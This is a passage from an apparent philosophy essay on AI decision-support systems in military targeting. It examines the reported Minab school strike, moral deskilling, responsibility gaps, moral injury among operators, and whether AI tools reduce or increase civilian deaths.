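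If one team took half an hour to review each target, a thousand targets a day would require 500 hours of work, or about 21 teams working around the clock. That is possible for the US military, so the total alone does not show that the reviews were hurried. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Cooper's public statement that AI can turn processes lasting hours or days into seconds, but this does not show whether the reviews were hurried either. AI may have shortened database searches, which could have given commanders more time to think, or it may have shortened the review itself, which would have given them less.

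On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In September, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. In November, the lawyers Amann and Dannenbaum called it a US strike and examined whether it violated international humanitarian law in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026).

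Most of what is known about AI's role in the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan's headline, which blames only AI, is therefore too simple. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not been adequately updated.

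Other comments are opinion. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

An outdated record can mislead people without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US intelligence mistook the building for a Yugoslav military agency, and its databases still listed the embassy at an old address. If Maven did recommend the school, it may have passed on the same kind of error faster. To show that it also displaced somebody's judgement, we would need to know who reviewed the target, what they could see, how long they had, and whether a recent picture would have shown them a school. The officials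 reportedly referred to overreliance, which suggests that the staff could have checked more than they did. Any complaint on the staff's behalf depends greatly on whether they chose not to check further or had no time.

The mistake at Minab, as reported, was also about a fact. If the staff believed that they were attacking a military site with no children in it, the question of how many children's lives the attack was worth never came up. Like the lender in Kant's example, they may have been able to judge, but about a situation that did not exist. This is a strong argument for better verification, but only indirect evidence that software keeps people from making moral judgements, because bad information from any source would have had the same effect. Central Command evidently saw the need for better verification, since The Yeshiva World reports that it has tightened its procedures and now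 uses more AI to verify intelligence.

### Moral deskilling

So far the question has been whether people judge particular attacks. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, is concerned about what happens to their judgement over a career. Vallor calls the loss of practised moral judgement through lack of use *moral deskilling*. The argument, which Dobos and colleagues also summarise, draws on Aristotle:

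1. Moral judgement is partly a skill. It involves noticing what matters in a situation, weighing it, reaching a conclusion and acting on it.
2. People acquire and keep skills through repeated practice.
3. Systems that settle moral questions, or allow people to skip them, take away some of that practice.
4. So people who rely on such systems for long enough will judge less well, and recruits who start out with them may never learn to judge well at all.

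If this is right, a deskilled commander would decide badly even with a whole afternoon to think and no computer involved. Dobos and colleagues add that such people would have to depend on the machine, and that they would still have the weakness after leaving the forces.

The best evidence for step 4 concerns skills that are not moral. In 2025 the physician Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The doctors may have looked less carefully once they were used to the software's help. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of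 the fall.

In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was on did worse at these tasks. This supports Vallor's argument, because targeting is far more like tracking an aircraft's position than moving its controls. The results also suggest that the loss of skill depends on whether people keep thinking while the automation is on.

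These findings can't be applied directly to moral judgement. Researchers can count adenomas and compare a pilot's estimate of position with the real one, but they have no such measure of whether a commander has become worse at deciding when six deaths are too many, because experienced officers disagree about the answer. Researchers could test parts of the skill, such as whether officers notice a clinic next to the target, raise it without prompting, and change their conclusion when it closes.

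No military study seems to have measured officers' moral judgement before and after years of using decision-support systems. In *Robots in the moral loop*, cadets spent three months with either a robot or a human adviser, and both groups made much the same initial choices in a dilemma. But the researchers did not give the cadets the dilemma at the start of the three months, and the study had no group without an adviser. Veterans can report in interviews that they feel their conscience has dulled, but interviews cannot easily separate the effect of the software from that of the war.

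Vallor acknowledges that technology might also improve moral skill. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal outcome in which software handles technical details, giving people more time for higher-level choices, such as how to comply with IHL. For example, a legal adviser who no longer spends the morning collecting maps could consider three difficult proportionality cases instead of one.

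That would help only if the adviser considered them. People also learn more from practice when they get feedback, and targeting staff seldom get much of the relevant kind. They may learn from combat assessment that the house was empty or that four people died, but not whether they were right to accept the risk. To learn that, they would have to argue about past attacks with colleagues, and a unit with 400 new nominations every shift is unlikely to make time for it.

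## Responsibility, blame and moral injury

A busy unit may never discuss most of its attacks, but it will have to discuss one that kills the wrong people. Suppose the commander in Version C approves the attack on the house without opening the file, and the bomb kills all six civilians. The enemy had moved its meetings elsewhere weeks earlier, and the file contained a report of the move.

On the agency account, responsibility normally goes with choice, but here the commander signed the order while hardly making a choice about the house. Whether the commander is responsible for the deaths depends on what kind of responsibility we mean.

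### Four kinds of responsibility

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome. The commander is causally responsible because there would have been no attack without the order. The pilot, the engineers who trained the model, and the superiors who wanted ten answers an hour are causally responsible too. This kind of responsibility does not imply fault. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road has caused the child's injuries without doing anything wrong.

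*Answerability* means being in a position to be asked for one's reasons for a decision and to give them. An inquiry can ask the commander why these six people died, but the commander could truthfully say only that the system recommended the attack and there was no time to check. That explains why the commander signed, but it is not a reason for bombing this house, so the commander has to answer for the attack without having reasons of his or her own.

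*Blameworthiness* means having done wrong without an adequate excuse. In a chapter on civilian harm caused by people working with AI, Devitt gives three conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances, and the ability to act as one intends. Ignorance excuses people unless they kept themselves ignorant. The commander did not know about the move because superiors had left no time to read the file, which is a partial excuse. But the commander knew that a score of 0.87 is wrong about 13 times in 100. If the eight unexamined houses have similar scores, approving them means attacking about one wrong house every hour. Devitt calls people reckless if they can foresee harm and do nothing to prevent it. A commander who keeps signing fits that description, even without knowing which house is wrong. How much blame remains depends on what else the commander could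 have done and what the consequences would have been.

*Legal liability* means being open to legal punishment or a legal duty to pay compensation. Failing to take feasible steps to verify a target breaches Article 57, and Article 91 of the same Protocol can require a state to pay compensation for its forces' breaches. Convicting the commander of a war crime would be much harder, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and the commander believed the house was an enemy meeting place. The ICTY accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians, so another court might be stricter. Still, the state could easily end up paying compensation without anyone going to prison.

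### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A product's instructions pass control from the maker to the user by describing how the product will behave. If someone burns down a house with an ordinary candle, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do. Its user can't predict this either, so neither has enough control to be blamed fairly.

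Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft, directed by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets. An army could decide to hold the officer who deployed it responsible, but that would be unjust, because the officer did not choose this target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes that the least we owe our enemies is that someone takes responsibility for killing them, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong.

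Sparrow thought that putting a person in charge of each attack would solve the problem for a while, but he added that a version of it remains when the person relies on an AI's judgement, like a fighter pilot whose display marks other aircraft as friends or enemies. Matthias explained the difficulty in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. An expert could check every diagnosis, but then nobody would need the software, which was meant for places that have no expert. Superiors use the system in Version C for much the same reason, since the staff cannot examine ten houses an hour. Checks thorough enough to make the commander fully answerable would remove most of the speed that the superiors wanted.

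This does not apply to Version B, which leaves time for such checks. Even in Version C, the gap is smaller than it looks. Nobody chose to kill these six civilians, but identifiable superiors chose a pace at which somebody was bound to approve attacks on wrong houses. They controlled the pace and could foresee the result, so they are to blame. But nobody can explain why this particular house was worth attacking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, and the loss of anyone to blame is only one of them.

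Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose filling the gap with "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing volunteers in advance to be responsible for whatever a military robot does. This would give victims' families someone to hold to account, and might make senior officers more careful about what they deploy. But a general who accepted blame this way would know even less about a particular attack than the commander did.

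Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, senior officers can be guilty of crimes that they should have prevented or punished. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2024) finds the doctrine's theoretical basis sound but raises serious concerns about applying it in practice. One problem is that the doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. If a subordinate commander made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for superiors to have prevented.

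### Blaming the nearest person

After an accident, someone usually gets the blame, often whoever was closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure that he or she had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

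One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators relied on readings from another tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error for the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But the designers had given them misleading information, and the managers had known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the accident.

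Devitt discusses a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive. The company faced no criminal charges, but the driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, since watching the road might have saved Herzberg. But decades of research had shown that people stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, and Uber had cut the number of staff in each car from two to one the year before the crash.

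The commander in Version C is even easier to blame than the Uber driver, because there is a signed order. An inquiry that looked only at the file would find that it contained a report of the enemy's move and that the commander had not read it.

However, not everyone who takes the blame is in a moral crumple zone. Devitt applies the idea to the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. According to the account Devitt quotes, the military punished twelve of the sixteen people involved, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. But the twelve included a general, so the blame did not fall only on the aircrew and the soldiers on the ground. Devitt's better point is that Médecins Sans Frontières never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

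### Too little responsibility and too much

Armies tend to blame civilian deaths on "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost control of themselves. These categories come from the political scientist Neta Crawford. Devitt adds a third, "cooked apples", for decent personnel whose institution has put them in a position where they cannot decide well. Devitt expects AI to put more people in this position, and thinks some could become detached, trusting the software and no longer feeling that the decisions are theirs. Others could take the blame for failures they could not control, or suffer moral injury. Language models may encourage detachment because their explanations are easy to follow. A user may be persuaded by reasons that are true but incomplete, and feel no need to look for others.

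Devitt places moral engagement between two bad states, as Aristotle placed each virtue between two vices. People who are morally engaged feel responsible for what they do. Those who are disengaged feel too little responsibility, and those with a moral injury feel more than their part in events warrants.

A person's dignity also depends on how much responsibility others assign to them. Suppose a superior tells the commander to forget about the house because the system really made the decision. The superior may mean this kindly, but is treating the commander as a piece of equipment. The claim is also untrue if the commander could have refused to sign. If superiors instead blame the commander alone, they treat the commander as a moral agent but exploit that status to protect themselves, which is close to what Kant meant by using someone merely as a means.

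Both responses misrepresent what the commander did. An accurate excuse is not disrespectful, just as it does not insult a careful driver to say that nobody could have stopped in time. Respecting the commander therefore requires an honest account of which choices were really available, even if it leaves the commander with some of the blame.

### Moral injury and drone crews

*Moral injury* is lasting distress after an event that violates a person's deep moral beliefs. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on emergency workers, quotes a definition that covers people who did the act, failed to prevent it, witnessed it or only learned about it. Symptoms include guilt, shame, withdrawal from other people and a loss of purpose. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that people can suffer it even when they followed the rules of engagement. It often accompanies post-traumatic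 stress disorder (PTSD), but a PTSD diagnosis requires exposure to death, serious injury or a similar threat, not a sense of having done or suffered a wrong.

Most people who face morally challenging situations do not develop a moral injury. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 people reported such a situation on deployment, but only eight scored above the cut-off for moral injury. Lack of control may be one risk factor. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* found, in a survey of 2,941 people, that the strongest predictors among stressful deployment experiences were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond in a threatening situation.

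Drone crews are the nearest comparison to users of decision-support systems, because they also take part in killing from a safe distance through a screen. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) studied 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event remotely. About 6 per cent met the symptom criteria for PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). The risk was higher for those who had seen more incidents in which bystanders died, and for those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death.

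Other findings conflict. *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) found that drone operators' risk of PTSD was, if anything, lower. But Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) cites a 2023 review in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms in general than crews aboard aircraft. The studies compare different groups, and Army and Air Force crews do different work. They also provide much more evidence about PTSD than about moral injury. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* reports that Congress wants the Pentagon to measure both.

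The Air Force results suggest that physical distance does not fully protect people, and that feeling responsible for a death is part of what harms them. The New York Times' *Troops Involved in Boat Strikes Face a ‘Moral Injury’ Risk, Experts Say* (2025) reported that American strikes on boats in the Caribbean could affect hundreds of personnel, including linguists, analysts and targeters, and that none of them had publicly expressed concerns.

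Decision-support systems may not affect their users in the way drones affect their crews. Drone crews may watch a man for days before they kill him and then see the bodies. Devitt calls operators who feel intensely connected to their targets "extreme moral witnesses". The commander in Version C sees only a line on a list, which may make moral injury less likely. But it might be worse to learn months later that one had approved the deaths of six people without thinking about them. None of these studies tested either possibility.

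Moral injury also does not show whether anyone has wronged the person who suffers it. A detached commander may feel no distress despite having had no chance to judge. A commander in Version B may decide carefully and justifiably to attack, and still be tormented by six deaths. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) follows Michael Walzer in holding that even a justified decision to kill leaves a "moral remainder". If so, some distress is an appropriate response to such a decision, and an army that eliminated it would make its commanders worse at recognising moral reasons.

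### The blank cartridge

Armies and prisons had ways of easing this burden long before AI. When Utah prepared to execute Ronnie Lee Gardner by firing squad in 2010, its procedures called for five officers, four with live rounds in their rifles and one with a blank. None of them would know who had the blank. UC Davis School of Law's *The Executioner's Conscience* asks why the state keeps this from them.

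The obvious reason for giving a firing squad a blank round is to spare the officers, because killing people on behalf of the state can do lasting damage. The Marshall Project's *Are Firing Squads the Future of Executions?* (2026) describes interviews with more than two dozen people involved in executions, many of whom had insomnia, anxiety or suicidal thoughts. The blank lets each officer think he or she may not have killed anyone.

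When one of the five rifles in a firing squad holds a blank, only *causal* responsibility is uncertain. All five officers agreed to shoot a man and pulled the trigger believing that their rifle probably held a live round. The one with the blank has as much to answer for as the other four. If the execution was right, none of them has anything to be ashamed of, and if it was wrong, the blank doesn't excuse any of them. An officer who takes comfort from the blank has therefore misunderstood what matters morally.

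The arrangement probably doesn't demean the officers if they know about the blank and accept it. Utah's shooters are police volunteers (Klein, *When Police Volunteer to Kill*). Adults may choose not to know something about their own past, just as some people choose not to learn the results of a genetic test. It would be demeaning if the state loaded the blank secretly, or told each of the five afterwards that theirs had been the harmless rifle, because the state would then be managing their consciences for them.

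In targeting, sparing someone the knowledge is much worse before the decision than after the attack. Devitt suggests that AI could reduce how much disturbing material operators see, for example by assessing the damage after an attack or by sharing distressing footage among a team. A commander who asks not to watch the footage after a carefully considered attack is like the officer who accepts the blank. The unit still has to learn what happened, but someone else can watch. Before the attack, the commander's position is different from that of the officers, who needed no more information to do their job because a court had already decided that Gardner should die. The commander still has to decide whether the people in the house should die, and cannot do that without knowing about the six civilians.

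Version C also resembles the firing squad because each person involved can think that somebody else did the killing, although nobody designed the system to comfort them. The analyst only passed on a score, the engineer only built a model, and the commander only approved a recommendation.

### Can a machine share responsibility?

If responsibility is spread among so many people, perhaps some of it belongs to the machine. Bode (2025) argues in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that agency in military decisions arises from the interaction between people and machines. It is distributed between them, and either can have the larger share. A system lets analysts find patterns in far more data than they could read, but it also leaves out context and influences what they notice. Adding a person at the end of such a process may give only the appearance of human control.

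This is a good description of how the attack on the house came about. But Bode draws on theories that count anything that takes part in a process as an actor, whether or not it is human. Software has agency in that sense, as does a jammed valve, but it does not follow that software can be to blame. If an inquiry assigned 70 per cent of the blame for six deaths to a model, no person would be held responsible for that share. Bode does not propose this, and points out that people's choices shape AI at every stage.

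One reason for keeping responsibility human is that it is a relation between persons, as Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, describes it in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026). Schwarz traces the word to the Latin for pledging something in return. On this view, being responsible means answering to other people, and it requires regarding those one harms as human beings, not data points. Schwarz fears that talk of "responsible AI" has reduced responsibility to a property that engineers can build into a product and lawyers can check, even though an act can be lawful without being ethical.

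The etymology proves little, since words often lose their original meaning. The idea of a relation is more useful because it shows why a model's explanation of the attack is not enough. A model can list the factors behind the 0.87, perhaps more clearly than an officer could. But it made no promise to the people in the house, and it will not be troubled by what happened to them or face their relatives. Soldiers rarely answer to the people they kill either, but others can ask for reasons on the victims' behalf. Sparrow thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. In Version C, they could learn who signed the order, but that person would have no reasons to give them.

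### Organisations and operators

Many would reply that the relatives should ask the armed forces, not the commander. Crawford distinguishes genuine accidents from *systemic* civilian harm, which results from an army's rules, procedures and training. She argues that armies often present systemic harm as accidental, and that military organisations should bear moral responsibility for it. Devitt adopts this view and adds that AI can build an organisation's priorities into thousands of decisions. If developers spend most of their time teaching a model to recognise military targets and very little teaching it to recognise protected buildings, it will be worse at recognising hospitals, however conscientious its user is.

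There are good reasons to hold the organisation responsible. Only the organisation can hire more staff, slow the pace or replace the model, and it is usually better able than any officer to pay compensation. Some philosophers object that an organisation cannot be a moral agent because it cannot feel guilt. But its leaders can feel guilt, and they can also change its procedures, which will do more than remorse to protect other families.

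Blaming the organisation can also mean that nobody has to answer because everyone contributed. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, sees responsibility spreading this way among designers, operators and policymakers, and wants particular people to have named roles for which they are accountable. If the organisation took all the blame, the commander's signature would again mean nothing.

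Two people can each be fully to blame for the same act, as when two men push a car off a cliff together. Blaming the superiors heavily for the pace in Version C therefore does not by itself clear the commander, who knew that some of the houses were wrong and may have been able to refuse. But if the superiors had ruled out every alternative to signing and would have punished a refusal severely, most of the blame is theirs. A commander in Version B who had all afternoon and signed on seeing the word "proportionate" has no such excuse.

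## Operators' dignity and the lives of civilians

Anyone who objects to decision-support software on the grounds of operators' dignity has to answer the best argument for it, which is that it saves lives. If the software helps commanders kill fewer civilians, those civilians have little reason to care how much judgement the commanders gave up. A family at risk of being bombed by mistake would rather have a rushed commander with correct information than a thoughtful one with the wrong building.

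### The humanitarian case

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report from the American research organisation CNA, drew on about 2,000 incidents in which military operations harmed civilians. In about half of the cases in Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken the civilians for a military target, although they had assumed that civilians usually died because they were close to a real one. Even when the target was real, attackers usually had not expected to harm anyone else.

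These findings are a problem for the dignity argument. Attackers who don't know civilians are present don't consider whether civilian deaths would be excessive. More time to weigh lives would have helped them only if they had used some of it to look again, but software that alerted them to the civilians might have helped.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four tools:

- One watches the area around a target and raises an alert if more people appear. Crews tend to fixate on the target and miss them.
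- Another compares the latest pictures with those used for the casualty estimate. It might notice that two more cars are now parked outside the house.
- A third warns that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew began following, for example because a family's car has taken the place of a fighter's in traffic.
- The last looks for protective symbols such as the red cross and red crescent.

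Unlike an analyst, a program can do this as well in the twelfth hour of a shift as in the first. All four tools also supply information without recommending an attack, and that information is mostly a reason to wait.

Software might also help predict harm that an attack causes later and further away. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) gives the example of an electrical substation that supports military capabilities but also powers homes, hospitals and water pumps. Disaster planners already use machine learning to simulate infrastructure failures, and a targeting staff could use similar models to estimate how many people would lose clean water.

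If such tools work, commanders may have a duty to use them. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and commanders would find it hard to justify leaving a reliable warning system off because they preferred their own judgement.

### Evidence for the gains

Lewis and Ilachinski's clearest example of reducing civilian harm did not involve AI. In 2009 analysts studied how international forces in Afghanistan were harming civilians, and commanders changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. Other things in the war changed too, but harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it.

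There is much less evidence about AI tools. Australian forces have tested software that recognises protective symbols in field experiments and found it useful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir program that searches for schools, hospitals and housing near a target. But Palantir was demonstrating its own product, and the customer decides how far the program searches, in which data, and how often.

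The disagreement over a strike in Kabul shows how hard it is to tell what such tools would achieve. On 29 August 2021 an American drone attacked a car that the US military believed was carrying a suicide bomber. The driver was an aid worker, and ten civilians died, including children. Lewis and Ilachinski think that an alert about people in the courtyard might have made the crew pause, and that software could have looked for signs that the driver was harmless, such as a stop at an aid organisation's office. Stewart and Hinds, two ICRC advisers, object in their post *Algorithms of war* (2023) that nobody can speed up the observation of daily life, because observers have to wait for people to go about it. Old video of Kabul would have been misleading anyway, since the Taliban had just taken over and an evacuation was under way. This objection holds for software that predicts behaviour from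 past patterns, but not for the courtyard alert, which would have depended only on what the camera showed at that moment.

People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the strike on the school at Minab. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts had missed changes in satellite images that AI would probably have caught. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets. Defense One (2026) instead took the strike as a sign that Maven lets the military choose targets faster than people can validate them, and Bloomberg's later report that Maven had recommended the site fits this view better. Both views could be right, because software contributed to the children's deaths by passing on an outdated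 record that might have been corrected if other software had compared old and new images.

Accuracy figures do not settle the matter either. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Those figures are now old, and they do not show how analysts with the software compare with analysts without it, which is the comparison that matters.

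Armies may also fail to buy the protective tools. Lewis and Ilachinski found no militaries seeking equipment to spare civilians. The United States has since cut staff who worked on reducing civilian harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the government ended a programme for reducing such harm, and that current and former officials believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of people hurt. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the command in charge of the Iran war cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Software that replaces nine such specialists has to make up for the loss of their work before civilians benefit.

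Nobody seems to have published a count of civilian deaths per strike with and without decision-support systems, but we can still pose the moral question using hypothetical numbers.

### Twelve deaths or eight

Suppose a staff working without AI carries out 100 strikes and causes 12 wrongful deaths, meaning civilian deaths in attacks that a careful and well-informed commander would not have ordered. A second staff, whose commanders approve most of an AI system's recommendations without judging them, carries out 100 strikes of the same military value and causes eight wrongful deaths.

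A **consequentialist**, who judges arrangements by their results, will choose the system because it saves four lives. The commanders' loss of agency may count as a bad result, but few people would think it as bad as four deaths. The consequentialist might reject the system if the commanders' judgement declined so much that they killed five more civilians in a later campaign when the system failed. This objection would still be about civilian lives, not the commanders' dignity, and the evidence for moral deskilling is too weak to estimate how many deaths it would cause.

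A Kantian cannot settle the question just by counting deaths. If premise 4 is true, the system's advantage does not cancel the wrong done to commanders who are left to sign off on decisions without exercising judgement. But a Kantian must also respect the civilians, and could hardly tell four of them that they had to die so that an officer could exercise moral agency.

In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, Pfaff (2020) argues that using such a system can be a way of respecting persons. Pfaff borrows a test from the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, under which people who follow a principle can be said to act for a person's sake if the principle sometimes benefits that person and never disadvantages them. A system passes this test if it puts nobody at greater risk.

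The totals do not show whether this system does. Suppose the unaided staff kills six young men and six other civilians, while the deferring staff kills seven young men and one other civilian. The system saves four lives overall but makes young men more likely to die, perhaps because its training data treated them as fighters. Those young men could not accept that the army had adopted it for their sake. A Kantian who relies on Pfaff's argument therefore needs to know who the eight victims are.

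A defender of victims' rights starts from each civilian's claim not to be killed and to have attackers take every feasible precaution. If using the system is a feasible precaution, civilians have a right to its use, and commanders' interest in judging for themselves does not override that right. But eight deaths do not become acceptable because 12 would have been worse. The families of the eight can still demand an explanation and compensation. If both using the system and checking its recommendations would have reduced the deaths to five, they can also ask why the staff did not do both.

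All three have reasons to prefer the system, at least if it doesn't shift the danger onto a particular group. The Kantian, though, also objects on the commanders' behalf.

### Three hundred strikes

Now suppose that the system finds targets so quickly that the staff carries out 300 strikes instead of 100, with the same error rate.

| | Strikes | Wrongful deaths per 100 strikes | Total wrongful deaths |
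|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided staff | 100 | 12 | 12 |
| Staff who largely defer | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Staff who largely defer | 300 | 8 | 24 |

The deferring staff is still more accurate, with a third fewer civilian deaths per strike, but it now kills twice as many civilians in total as the unaided staff. The two totals would be equal at 150 strikes, where eight deaths per 100 strikes comes to 12. At 300 strikes, the deferring staff's rate would have to fall to four deaths per 100 strikes to match the unaided staff's total. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend monitoring both the rate and the number of civilian deaths.

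For a consequentialist, the larger campaign may still be better if the extra 200 strikes shorten the war and so prevent more than 12 deaths. The retired general David Deptula recalls that restrictive rules once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asks how many people died as a result. His question is fair, but if commanders attack the most valuable targets first, the two-hundredth extra strike will probably achieve less than the first.

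If all the strikes hit the same population, Pfaff's defence no longer works for the Kantian, because the average civilian is now twice as likely to die. The defender of victims' rights would say that the lower error rate does not help the extra victims. Both could reply that the army should use the system for 100 strikes and stop there. The reversal is an argument against the additional strikes, and it counts against the system only if having the system leads to them.

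AI decision-support systems sometimes seem to increase destruction. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that Israel used AI to generate new targets in Gaza after it had exhausted a list compiled over several years, so that it could keep up the pace of strikes. A shortage of targets then no longer limits the attacks. But Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without these systems would destroy much less in a war between bitter enemies in a city. They might attack anyway, with worse information.

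### Clean hands

In the comparison at 100 strikes, an army that switched off the system to protect its commanders' moral agency would cause four more deaths. Critics can call this self-indulgent, since more of the people under attack would die so that the attackers could keep a clearer conscience.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about integrity. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams imagined a traveller, Jim, who finds a captain about to shoot twenty innocent villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably accept, but that the number of lives saved was not the only consideration, because Jim would become a killer and people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. Critics thought that by refusing, Jim would put his own moral purity ahead of nineteen lives. Williams later answered that refusal is self-indulgent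 if Jim is moved by the thought of his own purity, but not if he is moved by horror at killing the man in front of him.

This defence does not work for an army that switches off the system. Jim can refuse to kill anyone, but the unaided commanders still order 100 strikes, which wrongfully kill 12 people instead of eight. The commanders have thought harder about what they were doing, but that is little comfort to a family they bombed by mistake, and it does not make them less responsible for the killing.

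Most operators are also not being self-indulgent. They complain that superiors deny them a fair chance to do a job they must answer for, and a commander who asks for time to read the file is hardly doing so to feel virtuous. But the four deaths remain a reason against granting the request, however good the motive.

Michael Walzer argued in his 1973 essay on "dirty hands" that a political leader may be right to do something terrible to prevent a disaster and still be guilty of a wrong. Similarly, an army might be right to have commanders defer, but still owe them an honest explanation and protection from blame for errors they could not have caught. Under this compromise, the commanders' claim remains valid but does not decide what the army does.

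The dignity argument may not even apply when deferring is the only way to save four lives, because premise 4 does not cover arrangements that necessity forces on superiors. Superiors then have an excellent reason to require deference, and asking commanders to accept this for the civilians' sake does not treat the commanders as incapable of moral choice. The argument still applies when superiors could have saved the same lives by hiring more reviewers or ordering fewer strikes.

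### Judgement as a safeguard

Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the interests of operators and civilians align, because an operator's judgement helps keep civilians alive. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that decision support can degrade the judgement that legal compliance depends on, and that protection then gradually weakens as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessment.

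Lewis and Ilachinski describe an attack helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew had time to look from another angle and saw that the two were children. In 2010, according to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, Houston Cantwell was flying an F-16 over an army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from a town. The rules allowed Cantwell to bomb the buildings. But the fire was doing little damage and the bombs would have destroyed nearby houses, so Cantwell and another pilot held back, and a gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers 15 minutes later. Software that checked only whether the rules permitted bombing would not have saved the people in those houses.

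Such stories show that judgement sometimes protects civilians, although people seldom tell stories in which it failed. But the reply makes the operators' dignity redundant as a reason to protect their judgement. If we should protect Cantwell's judgement because it saves families, the families' claim to life is reason enough, and we don't need to add that a pilot who followed a screen would have suffered an indignity.

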